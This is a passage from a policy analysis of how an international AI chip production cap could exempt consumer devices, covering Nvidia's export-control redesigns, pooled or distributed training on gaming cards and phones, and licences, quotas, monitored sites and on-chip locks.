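A production cap would need a different reference point, because it would be meant to protect civilian products. If governments tied the limit to the best gaming card on sale, manufacturers could raise it by making gaming cards more powerful, and AI companies would have good reason to pay them to do so.

Governments could instead set the limit at a fixed share of the fastest accelerator's TPP. If the share were a fifth, the H100 would have put the limit at about 3,200 in 2022, too low to exempt the RTX 4090. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, has a TPP of 36,000, which would raise the limit to 7,200, enough to exempt the RTX 5090. However, MIRI's draft would also restrict the design of faster AI chips. If accelerators stopped improving, the limit would stop rising while gaming cards continued to approach it.

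A timetable agreed in advance would be harder to manipulate. The January 2025 US rule originally included one, which would have raised the limit for chips without HBM from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. That is about 7 percent a year, much slower than the growth in gaming cards' TPP, so a cap that rose on a similar timetable would still affect more consumer products over time.

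Under an international agreement, each unscheduled change could also become a dispute between governments. MIRI's draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to the treaty's technical body, which could adjust it as products change. If the United States and China disagreed about a new limit, the old one would presumably stay in force, and ordinary chips would keep improving while the two governments negotiated.

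## How have chip designers responded to performance limits?

Chip designers have usually responded to performance limits by cutting the feature that a rule measured and keeping the others. Nvidia did this after both of the main US export rules on AI chips, and each time it sold the redesigned chip in China for about a year before officials restricted it. Those rules only affected who could buy chips. Under a production cap, a redesigned chip could also take up scarce factory capacity, leaving less for phone and PC chips.

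### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule restricted only chips that reached both its performance limit and its link-speed limit, so a chip below either one was not restricted. Nvidia cut the A100's total link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s and called the result the A800. It did this without a new die by switching off four of the A100's 12 links, which run at 50 GB/s each. Other important specifications stayed the same or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*.

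According to Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip* (2022), the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, before the government published the rule. Nvidia had some warning, because a restriction in August had already put $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk (Fortune, 2023). By early November, Chinese sellers were advertising computers with the new chip, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022).

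Nvidia then made a similar version of the H100, the H800. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. The table compares these chips with the later H20, using 80 GB versions of the first four.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
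| Link speed (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,040 | 2,040 | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 96 |

Slower links matter only while chips are waiting for data from each other. If they spend a share c of their training time waiting, and each transfer now takes r times as long, the new speed is roughly:

relative speed = 1 / (1 − c + c × r)

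With c at 10 percent, an A800 trains at 95 percent of an A100's speed and an H800 at 89 percent of an H100's. The loss grows if the chips communicate more, but engineers can reduce it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, partly by arranging the work to suit the slower links. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

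In October 2023 US officials dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on performance density "to preempt future workarounds" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). Dropping the link-speed test would have been enough to restrict the A800 and H800, because both chips already exceeded the main performance limit, although officials said the density limit would capture them, according to Export Compliance Daily.

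### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 around the 2023 rule, whose main limits did not cover memory or the links between chips. The H20 is 85 percent slower at arithmetic than an H100, but its links are equally fast and its memory is larger and faster. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, where the lighter tier of controls began. Nvidia built it on the H100's large die, so its performance density is only 2.9, which is also below the limit for that tier.

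Because of its fast memory, the H20 can generate text for a single user faster than an H100, as the previous section calculated. With many users at once, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them, so arithmetic eventually becomes the bottleneck. For a model with 8-bit parameters, that happens at about:

number of users = arithmetic speed / (2 × memory bandwidth)

The result is 37 users for the H20 and 295 for the H100. The H20 is faster for small groups, but the H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and can eventually serve almost seven times as many. Counting the memory that stores each user's conversation, which this comparison ignores, would favour the H20. For training, the H20 is much weaker.

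Nvidia's H20 chip brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025, about a tenth of the company's revenue (Nvidia, 2025). On 9 April, US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". This brought back interconnect bandwidth as a test, which officials had dropped 18 months earlier.

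In late July 2025 the US government signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 it also made H200 sales possible, although the H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H100's design family to China in one quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

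Other companies also redesigned chips for China. Intel reduced the communication speed of its Gaudi 2 accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*. AMD designed the MI309, a weaker version of its MI300, but US officials still considered it too powerful to sell without a licence, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #H800*.

### Gaming cards trimmed for China

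The 2023 rule also affected Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, as Digitimes reported. Nvidia could have notified officials before exporting it and waited to see if they objected. Instead, it introduced a slightly weaker card for China, the RTX 4090 D, within about two months. It did the same with the next generation:

| Card | Year | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
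| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 5,300 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090 D | 2023 | 4,700 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 6,700 | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D | 2025 | 4,750 | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 2025 | 4,750 | 24 | 1,344 |

The first two Chinese versions are both just below the limit of 4,800. Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D by switching off 11 percent of the graphics cores, which slowed games a little. The RTX 5090 D has as many graphics cores as the ordinary card, so it runs games about equally well, but its advertised AI speed is 29 percent lower. Its memory was the same as the ordinary card's until August 2025, when Nvidia introduced the V2, four months after officials began restricting chips by memory bandwidth.

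This was a fairly good outcome for gamers, and it suggests that designers could make gaming cards less useful for AI under a production cap without spoiling them for games. But the first RTX 5090 D kept its memory bandwidth, which matters most when running a model for one user, so a rule based only on TPP would have limited AI use less than the card's lower TPP suggests.

### Mining limits and rebuilt cards

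In 2021 Nvidia tried to limit the use of its gaming cards for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, because miners were buying so many that gamers could not get enough. It designed the RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and run it at roughly half speed, then added similar limits to other cards. Nvidia also sold separate processors for miners, and sales of these brought in about $550 million in its 2022 fiscal year.

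The first limiter failed within weeks, partly because of a mistake by Nvidia. By May 2022 miners could run the later cards at full speed too. The limiter may have discouraged some miners in the meantime, but its effect on prices is hard to isolate. Card prices fell in 2022 as mining became less profitable, and Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

In November 2023 Wccftech reported that workshops in China were rebuilding thousands of RTX 4090 gaming cards for AI servers. Even 10,000 of these cards would provide only as much computing power as about 3,300 H100s, or a ten-thousandth of the AI computing power made in 2026. But a gaming card that was exempt from a cap when it left the factory could still end up in a data centre, and its original specifications could be unreliable after it was modified.

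### What would a redesign gain under a production cap?

An export rule does not limit total production. When Nvidia made an A800 instead of an A100, it used about the same amount of silicon and memory. Under an output cap, a redesigned chip that was exempt or counted for less against the cap would add to production, taking wafers and memory that phone and PC makers could have used.

The H20 shows how large the effect could be. Suppose governments allow 100,000 H100-equivalents, measured by TPP. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, so a manufacturer could make far more of them:

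| | If all are H100s | If all are H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allowed | 100,000 | 668,000 |
| Wafers needed | 1,950 | 10,400 |
| HBM needed (GB) | 8 million | 64 million |

The wafer figures use the earlier estimate of 64 large dies per wafer. They assume that 80 percent of those dies are good enough for H100s and all are good enough for H20s, which use little more than half of the die's processing blocks. The extra wafers could make about 4.6 million phone processors. If three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM could be made in place of each gigabyte of HBM, the extra memory would be enough for about 10 million laptops with 16 GB each.

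AI companies would not choose H20s to train large models, but they might choose them to run those models. If the right to make one H100-equivalent cost $10,000, a manufacturer would need only $1,500 worth of rights to make an H20. A cap that counted only chips with a TPP above 4,800 would not limit H20s.

Governments could reduce this incentive by counting each chip by its strongest feature:

count = the largest of TPP / 15,824, memory bandwidth / 3,350 and HBM / 80

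An H20 would then count as 1.2 H100s, so the same cap would allow only about 83,000 H20s. Designers could still improve features outside the formula, so officials would have to revise it as chips changed.

The January 2026 export rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States, and exporters must explain any changes to their specifications. Exports to China cannot exceed half of US shipments of the same product, so a chip made only for China would have an export limit of zero. This makes it pointless to design special chips for China. A production cap could not fully copy these conditions, because phone and PC makers need new chips every year.

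The same rule is the closest precedent for protecting other buyers' factory capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to certify that chips made for China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers for similar or more advanced chips. A cap could require a similar promise to phone and PC makers, but to check it, officials would need to see how TSMC and the memory makers divide their output.

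### Do limits in silicon last longer than limits in software?

Limits built into silicon probably last longer than limits in software. Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, and no well-known case has emerged of customers restoring its full link speed. The mining limiter relied on software and firmware (software stored on the device), and it failed in little more than a year. The comparison is imperfect because the limiter also had a harder job. It had to recognise mining and leave games alone, whereas the A800's links are slow whatever the chip is doing.

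*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists physical limits on links between chips as one possible way to enforce caps on computing. DeepSeek's use of the H800, whose links are limited to 400 GB/s, shows that such a limit would have to be far stricter to prevent large training runs.

A manufacturer can limit a chip in silicon by permanently disabling circuits after making the die or by leaving them out of the design. Disabling them is cheaper, because one design can serve several products, but it is riskier under an international agreement. A government that left the agreement could take dies whose circuits had not yet been disabled and finish the best ones as full accelerators. If the circuits had been left out, the government would first need a different design and new wafers, which would take months. Inspectors might therefore accept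 disabled circuits in finished gaming cards but count any unfinished dies as AI chips.

### Would approving designs before production close the gap?

Requiring approval before production could stop a chip like the H20, because reviewers could reject a design that met every numerical limit but was clearly meant for AI. They would have noticed that the H20 was slower at arithmetic than an H100 but had faster memory. But approval could not stop people from rebuilding finished products, and it would work only if reviewers could trust the information they received.

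The nearest precedent is a US rule from January 2025, which approves companies rather than designs. A plant can ship an advanced chip without a licence if a trusted designer confirms that the chip is below the performance limit. Otherwise, either the plant or an approved packaging company can verify the number of transistors (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025).

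The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the bureau preferred to rely on facts that factories could check, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. Designers may misstate a chip's performance, and contracts can prevent the factory from examining the design file. Even with the file, the factory may find performance hard to assess. A customer can also order a die that stays below a limit and have another company package it into a product that exceeds the limit.

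Designers could get around a limit on transistor counts by splitting an AI chip into smaller designs that each fell below it. In November 2026 the bureau stopped accepting transistor counts for designers in China, Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries, leaving them only the trusted-designer route. The aim was to stop Chinese-owned shell companies from splitting chips this way, according to 이형두 (2026) of the Korean newspaper ETNews. A reviewer who approved each design separately could also miss such splitting, so approval would have to cover the finished package as well as each die.

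Designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for approved status. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved the deadline to 31 December, partly to give itself more time to process applications, according to its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). The bureau expected the change to add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours for each company, which is a small part of the delay.

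Checking every design would be much more work. Governments could limit the delay by letting companies make test chips without approval and reviewing the design while engineers tested them. Production would start on time if the review finished before the tests did. Governments could also skip the review for phone processors and other chips far below the limits, in line with Sastry and colleagues' advice to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from such controls. Gaming cards, server processors and chips for cars and robots would then face the longest delays.

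A design file is among a chip company's most valuable secrets, and under MIRI's draft treaty both American and Chinese officials might want to see it. Reviewers could ask for less, such as the number of arithmetic units, their clock speed, and the memory and link connections. A laboratory could then check a sample of finished chips against that description. This would keep most of the design secret, but inspectors would find hidden or disabled circuits only if they examined the die closely.

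Reviewers with more discretion would also face more political pressure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Under a production cap, AI companies would have similar reasons to lobby for lenient decisions. Fixed limits are easier for designers to work around, but companies can plan for them. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20 shows how expensive an unexpected decision can be once a product is in production.

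## Could exempt consumer devices be pooled to train a large AI model?

Nobody could secretly train a leading AI model on the world's phones and home computers today, because it would take hundreds of millions of them. Gaming cards are a more serious loophole in a civilian exemption, because a government could legally buy thousands of them and put them in one building, which would avoid most of the problems of pooling. If training methods keep improving, the government would need fewer cards each year.

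### Why many weak chips do not make a strong cluster

No phone or gaming PC has enough memory to train a large AI model alone. During training, a computer typically stores about 16 bytes for each of the model's parameters, which hold the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and a record of earlier corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 14 H100s, 35 RTX 5090 gaming cards or 140 phones with 8 GB each. Each pooled device would have to store a piece of the model and constantly exchange data with the others.

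Home internet connections are far too slow to pool consumer devices for training a large model. In the simplest method, several copies of the model each process different text, then average their corrections to the parameters before the next step. In a model with 70 billion parameters, each copy's corrections come to about 140 GB. Two H100s in the same server can exchange that much in less than a second, but a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would need 15.6 hours to send it. Over 100,000 steps, the uploads alone would take almost 180 years.

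People also switch off their PCs and take their phones out of range. If 100 PCs share one copy of a model and each has a 1 percent chance of dropping out in any hour, at least one will drop out in 63 percent of hours. The others then have to wait or repeat some work, unless the organiser keeps spare PCs. Volunteers may also send false results, which the organiser has to detect.

Gaming cards also cost more to power. An RTX 5090 uses almost four times as much energy as an H100 for the same training work. It draws up to 575 watts and does about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second in training, while the H100 draws 700 watts and does 989 trillion. The H100's lead is larger here than in the TPP scores because the RTX 5090 runs at half speed when it adds up results in 32-bit precision, as training usually requires.

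### How training works across distant sites

Engineers can reduce communication by letting each site train alone for longer. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it for perhaps 500 steps. It then sends the other sites the total change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the model, and resume training.

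They can also compress what they send. If each site sends only the largest 2 percent of its changes, at two bytes each, the 70-billion-parameter model requires 2.8 GB, which takes 19 minutes to send at 20 megabits per second. The site does this once every 500 steps, instead of spending 15.6 hours sending data at every step.

Each site still needs enough memory for the whole model, so DiLoCo suits small data centres better than homes. Another approach divides the model's layers among the participants, who pass their results along a chain. With a typical 70-billion-parameter model, each participant must upload about 33 kilobytes per token. A 20-megabit connection can handle 76 tokens a second, while an RTX 5090 holding one thirty-fifth of the model could process about 5,000. In 2025 the start-up Pluralis reported a way to compress these transfers by up to 99 percent. That would let the connection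 keep up with the card in this example, although long-distance delays would remain.

The table shows some of the largest public runs over the internet. The FLOP figures assume six operations per parameter for each token.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | – | Mixed GPUs, for further training of an existing model |
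| Node0 (Pluralis) | 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | Volunteers' graphics cards with at least 16 GB |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 20 sites at a time, each with eight B200s |

Training Covenant-72B took almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training, but it did not use consumer hardware. Eight B200s have just enough memory to train a model of that size, which is one reason to use them instead of gaming cards.

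Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the largest successful decentralised training run was about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. If he meant Covenant-72B, his estimate implies that training a leading model takes about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier. At the growth rate Ansari cites, the computation used to train leading models would have grown about sixfold in that time, so the gap has narrowed only slightly.

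AI companies already spread training across their own data centres, which have accelerators and fast private connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that companies have trained several leading models this way, and distinguishes this from community projects with no central control. It estimates that start-ups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. In *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), the cryptocurrency investor Jake Brukhman is enthusiastic about decentralised training, which he sees as a third competitor in the AI race alongside the United States and China.

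A Microsoft patent describes training AI on idle gaming PCs and perhaps rewarding their owners, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train on Their Idle PCs* (2026). The patent suggests that an organiser might recruit devices openly instead of hacking them, though it does not show that the idea would be profitable.

### How many of the world's devices would it take?

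Plan A is a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues set it out in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario they describe as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Alexander reports their estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. He does not give the calculation, but rough assumptions produce a similar figure.

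| Devices | Number in use | Average 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 5 billion | 1 | 5.1 million |
| PCs without gaming cards | 1.3 billion | 2 | 2.6 million |
| PCs with gaming cards | 200 million | 30 | 6.1 million |
| All devices | 6.5 billion | – | 13.8 million |

Even at full speed, all these devices together would provide less than half of the AI computing power made in 2026. They would equal about a seventh of the 100 million H100-equivalents that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the same group, projected the world would have by December 2027.

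The share of devices needed for one training run is:

share = C / (P × h × e × T)

C is the computation in the run, and P is the combined peak speed of all the devices, here 1.36 × 10^22 operations per second. h is the fraction of the day the devices work, e is the fraction of their peak speed they achieve, and T is the length of the run in seconds. If C is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the devices work eight hours a day at 20 percent of their peak speed, and the run lasts 100 days, the run needs 6.4 percent of the devices, or about 415 million. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

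| Assumption changed | Share of devices needed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Run takes 10^26 FLOP | 1.3% |
| Run takes 10^27 FLOP | 13% |
| Devices work all day | 2.1% |
| Run lasts a year | 1.7% |
| Devices achieve 40% of peak speed | 3.2% |
| Devices achieve 0.5% of peak speed | 255% (impossible) |

Efficiency matters most, because nobody has measured it for hundreds of millions of phones and PCs, and it could be very low. A model with a trillion parameters would need the memory of about 2,000 devices with 8 GB each, so 415 million devices could hold about 207,000 copies. If each copy processed one text of 4,000 tokens per step, together they would process about 830 million tokens per step. Developers usually process tens of millions, because using many more improves the model very little. Most of the devices' work would be wasted even if their connections were perfect.

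Under the original assumptions, the training run would take 29 million gaming PCs instead of the 415 million average devices. Those PCs would be less than half a percent of the world's phones and computers. If each drew 300 watts, the electricity would cost about $1 billion at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity for H100s doing the same run would cost about $40 million, not counting cooling and the rest of the server.

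Alexander argues that China might just manage to enlist 5 to 10 percent of the world's computers but could not do it secretly. This seems right, and enlisting 29 million gaming PCs would also be hard to hide, because many owners would notice the heat, the noise and the constantly busy internet connection.

### What Plan A would do about phones and PCs

If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double from its present level, governments could combine Plan A's two remedies, which are tradable permits and chips redesigned so they cannot train AI. They could do this by requiring permits only for chips without the new design.

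Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. That forecast implies production growth of about 8 percent a year. But the TPP of Nvidia's top gaming cards has risen by about 28 percent a year, fast enough to double in less than three years. If governments measured production by its usefulness for AI, they might have to act before 2030 even if device sales stayed flat.

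Buyers would not need a licence under either approach, but permits would in effect tax them. Suppose manufacturers want to sell 120 ordinary laptops but have permits for only 100. The permit price rises until 20 buyers choose a redesigned laptop or keep their old one. If it reaches $50, the other 100 buyers each pay about $50 more.

Gamers would pay the most if permits were based on computing power. An RTX 5090 has about 19 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an Apple A17 Pro phone processor, so a permit that added $5 to the price of the phone would add $96 to the price of the card. If governments issued one permit per device, the permit would add the same amount to the price of each.

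Redesigned chips would avoid this drawback, but how they would work is unclear. Graphics and AI both depend heavily on multiplying matrices, so a chip that could not do this at all would be useless for modern games. Keep the Future Human, a website that calls for limits on advanced AI, describes chips with a built-in list of other chips they may connect to. Such a list could stop people from building large clusters with fast direct links, but it would not stop DiLoCo, which can send its updates over an ordinary internet connection. Software that recognised AI training and slowed it down might fail, as Nvidia's mining limiter did.

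A more realistic aim would be to make consumer chips much slower at training. If a redesign made them ten times slower and training methods became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, those gains would offset the slowdown in about two years. Games and photo apps that use the same circuits would probably perform worse too. Billions of older devices would keep their original chips until their owners replaced them.

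### Gaming cards in one building

A government that wanted to cheat could buy gaming cards through ordinary shops or shell companies and connect them with fast network equipment, without involving the public. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that gaming cards could substitute for data-centre chips.

The table shows how many RTX 5090s a government would need to finish a training run in 100 days if each card ran at 30 percent of its peak training speed. The cost is based on the launch price of $1,999 per card and excludes the other computer parts.

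| Training run | Cards | Cost of cards | Electricity demand of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 1,800 | $3.7 million | 1.1 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 184,000 | $370 million | 106 megawatts |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 920,000 | $1.8 billion | 530 megawatts |

The largest cluster would use as much electricity as a city, which would be hard to hide. Its orders would also stand out, because top cards are a small part of the market. The smallest cluster would use no more electricity than a modest factory, and its cards would be a tiny part of worldwide sales. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of all three clusters, since each is far above 16 H100-equivalents, but inspectors would have to find them first.

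A government could also divide the smallest cluster among several sites, which is the danger Scher and Thiergart describe for small data centres. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s count as 15.7 H100-equivalents and have 1,184 GB of memory, which is below both of the draft's limits for unmonitored clusters but barely enough to hold a 70-billion-parameter model for training. Fifty such sites could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days if they lost little time to communication. Each site's cards would draw only 21 kilowatts, and the sites could exchange compressed updates over ordinary business connections. The run would be illegal, but no single site would be large enough to require inspection.

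For the largest runs, smuggled accelerators might be a better choice than gaming cards. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. In training speed, 920,000 RTX 5090s equal only about 195,000 H100s. The smuggled chips probably went to many buyers, so the estimate does not show that anyone could assemble them in one secret cluster.

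If inspectors tracked every new accelerator, smuggling accelerators would become harder, while gaming cards would remain easy to buy. This difference could matter more as a secret project aged. In an online discussion of Plan A hosted by the AI Futures Project, one reader pointed out that accelerators may mostly fail after about five years, so a hidden cluster would eventually run out of working chips. A project that used exempt gaming cards could keep buying replacements.

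Plan A already accounts for some cheating. *Introducing Plan A*, another essay by Alexander, reports that inspectors could probably trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. If the world had 100 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent would be 1.5 million. Even 920,000 gaming cards would add only 13 percent to the hidden computing power of a government that held all of those missing chips. The cards would matter much more to a country that had no hidden accelerators.

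The danger also depends on what everyone else is allowed to build. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, say a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with legal projects, because about 99 percent of the computing power for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. In the online discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project agreed that 100,000 hidden GPUs would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, but thought they might bring one under a long worldwide pause, when nobody else would be making progress. A strict production cap would be closer to the pause than to Plan A. In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project treats its modelling of secret projects as only a best guess.

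### What if training needs less computing power?

The strongest reason to doubt a permanent consumer exemption is that algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, the 920,000 gaming cards needed to train a leading model would fall to about 102,000 after two years and 11,400 after four. After six years, 1,260 cards would be enough, and they would draw about 0.7 megawatts and fit in an ordinary commercial building.

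The site If Anyone Builds It accepts that AI's need for enormous computing power "won't last forever", and supports a ban on AI research as well as limits on chips. Alexander argues that neither side of the Plan A agreement can check that the other is keeping it once university-scale hardware can train a dangerous model, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers. He treats this as a reason to finish the necessary safety research within a few decades.

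Algorithmic progress might be much slower under a cap. A participant in the online discussion claimed that about 90 percent of it depends on large amounts of computing power, either because researchers need that power to test ideas or because the improvements only help very large models. If a cap slowed progress to a tenth of its former rate, the number of cards needed would fall only from 920,000 to about 476,000 after six years. The source of past progress is therefore one of the most important uncertainties for an exemption.

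A sudden breakthrough would be more dangerous than gradual progress because governments would have no time to adjust the exemption. Another participant feared that researchers would probably find and publish a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted legal restrictions on sharing such research. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes a reply that methods needing far less computing power than leading models use have been rare, and that there is no reason Plan A would make them more common. But a cap would give researchers a new reason to look for such methods, so their past rarity is weaker evidence that they would stay rare.

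Plan A's rules on research could make the problem worse. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns that anyone who broke the agreement could immediately use all the forbidden algorithms. Its main concern is companies and countries with large data centres, but the owner of a hidden cluster of gaming cards could read the same publications. The publication ban in MIRI's draft would protect the consumer exemption for longer, but it would be much harder on researchers.

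## Which form of civilian exemption would leak least?

For AI accelerators, an exemption that applied only inside monitored sites would probably leak least, because inspectors could keep counting the chips after the sale. Such an exemption would be impractical for phones and laptops, but governments could exempt those by type of chip at little risk. Most other civilian users would need a mixture of licences, quotas and checks on where the chips go.

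The evidence comes from exemptions in other rules. A US export rule from January 2025 would have let institutions in most countries buy about 1,700 advanced AI chips a year without a licence, but the government never enforced it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a much longer record. Some of its exemptions shrank almost to nothing, while another still allows thousands of tonnes a year.

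### Five ways to exempt civilian users

| Exemption by | Who decides | What officials check | Likely abuse | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | Officials who set hardware limits | Specifications, once, before sale | Redesigned chips and bulk buying | Buyers of phones, PCs and gaming cards |
| Licensed user | A licensing office | The buyer's identity and owners, and who uses the chips | Shell companies, resale and renting out computing time | Hospitals, carmakers and small laboratories |
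| Reserved quota | Governments, advised by scientists or industry | Total sales and each buyer's share | Inflated requests and resale | National laboratories and universities |
| Monitored site | Inspectors | The number of chips and what they run | Disguised AI training | Supercomputer centres |
| Technical lock | Whoever issues the digital keys | Whether the lock still works | Tampering and stolen keys | Users with private data |

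The forms differ most in what happens after the sale. A rough estimate of the leak is:

hidden chips = exempt chips sold per year × share diverted × years before officials notice

Suppose governments exempt 100,000 accelerators a year and buyers divert 2 percent of them. If nobody checks during the chips' five-year life, 10,000 end up in hidden clusters. If inspectors count the chips every month, no more than about 170 diverted chips are undetected at any time. Officials can then stop supplying the buyers responsible, although counting does not recover the chips already diverted.

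An exemption by type has no later check at all. That is acceptable for a phone processor but risky for a top gaming card.

Licences identify who buys the chips, but the buyer may not be the one using them. The January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China lets officials consider applications case by case if exporters check their customers and guard against misuse by remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The safeguard against remote misuse matters because a licensed hospital could keep its chips on site and rent them to an AI company at night. Identity checks also work poorly if sellers do not share information. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one cloud company can divide its work among several others.

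A quota limits leakage from the start, since a reserve of 50,000 chips a year cannot leak more than that. It doesn't show which buyers are honest, so it works best alongside a licence or inspections.

An exemption for a particular use would be much weaker if no one monitored the site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows. These systems can run on the same accelerators as a language model, so a company could declare a recommender system and then switch to a language model.

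Inspectors at a monitored site have a better chance of noticing the switch. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. If 10 of a centre's 1,000 jobs were AI training and the software was right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 others. Inspectors could examine those 60 or so jobs by hand. But nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to fool it, so inspectors could not rely on it alone.

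### Could a lock on the chip replace inspectors?

A lock would make the chip enforce the terms of its exemption. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small security circuits across the chip each hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence with a valid digital signature. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

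Another kind of lock would check where the chip is. A trusted server sends a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is:

distance in km = response time in milliseconds × 200 / 2

A reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's secret key as the main weakness, because someone who extracted it could answer from another computer and fake the chip's location.

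Neither lock could detect what the chip was being used for. A meter counts operations the same way whether they process a brain scan or train a language model. Ten H100s running all year at 40 percent of peak speed do about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so eight or nine hospitals with ten chips each could together reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. To prevent that, a lock would also have to limit the chips' connections to other sites.

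Locks are also years away. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that on-chip meters lacked working prototypes, and estimated that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread use another four. A programme that began in early 2027 would therefore reach widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035. The H100 already counts operations, but its counters are for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them through the chip's firmware.

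A lock can also shut out honest users. If a hospital's chips needed a new licence every day, a network fault could stop its scanners. Loading three months' allowance in advance would avoid this, but a thief could then use a stolen chip for three months.

### The exemption for 1,700 chips

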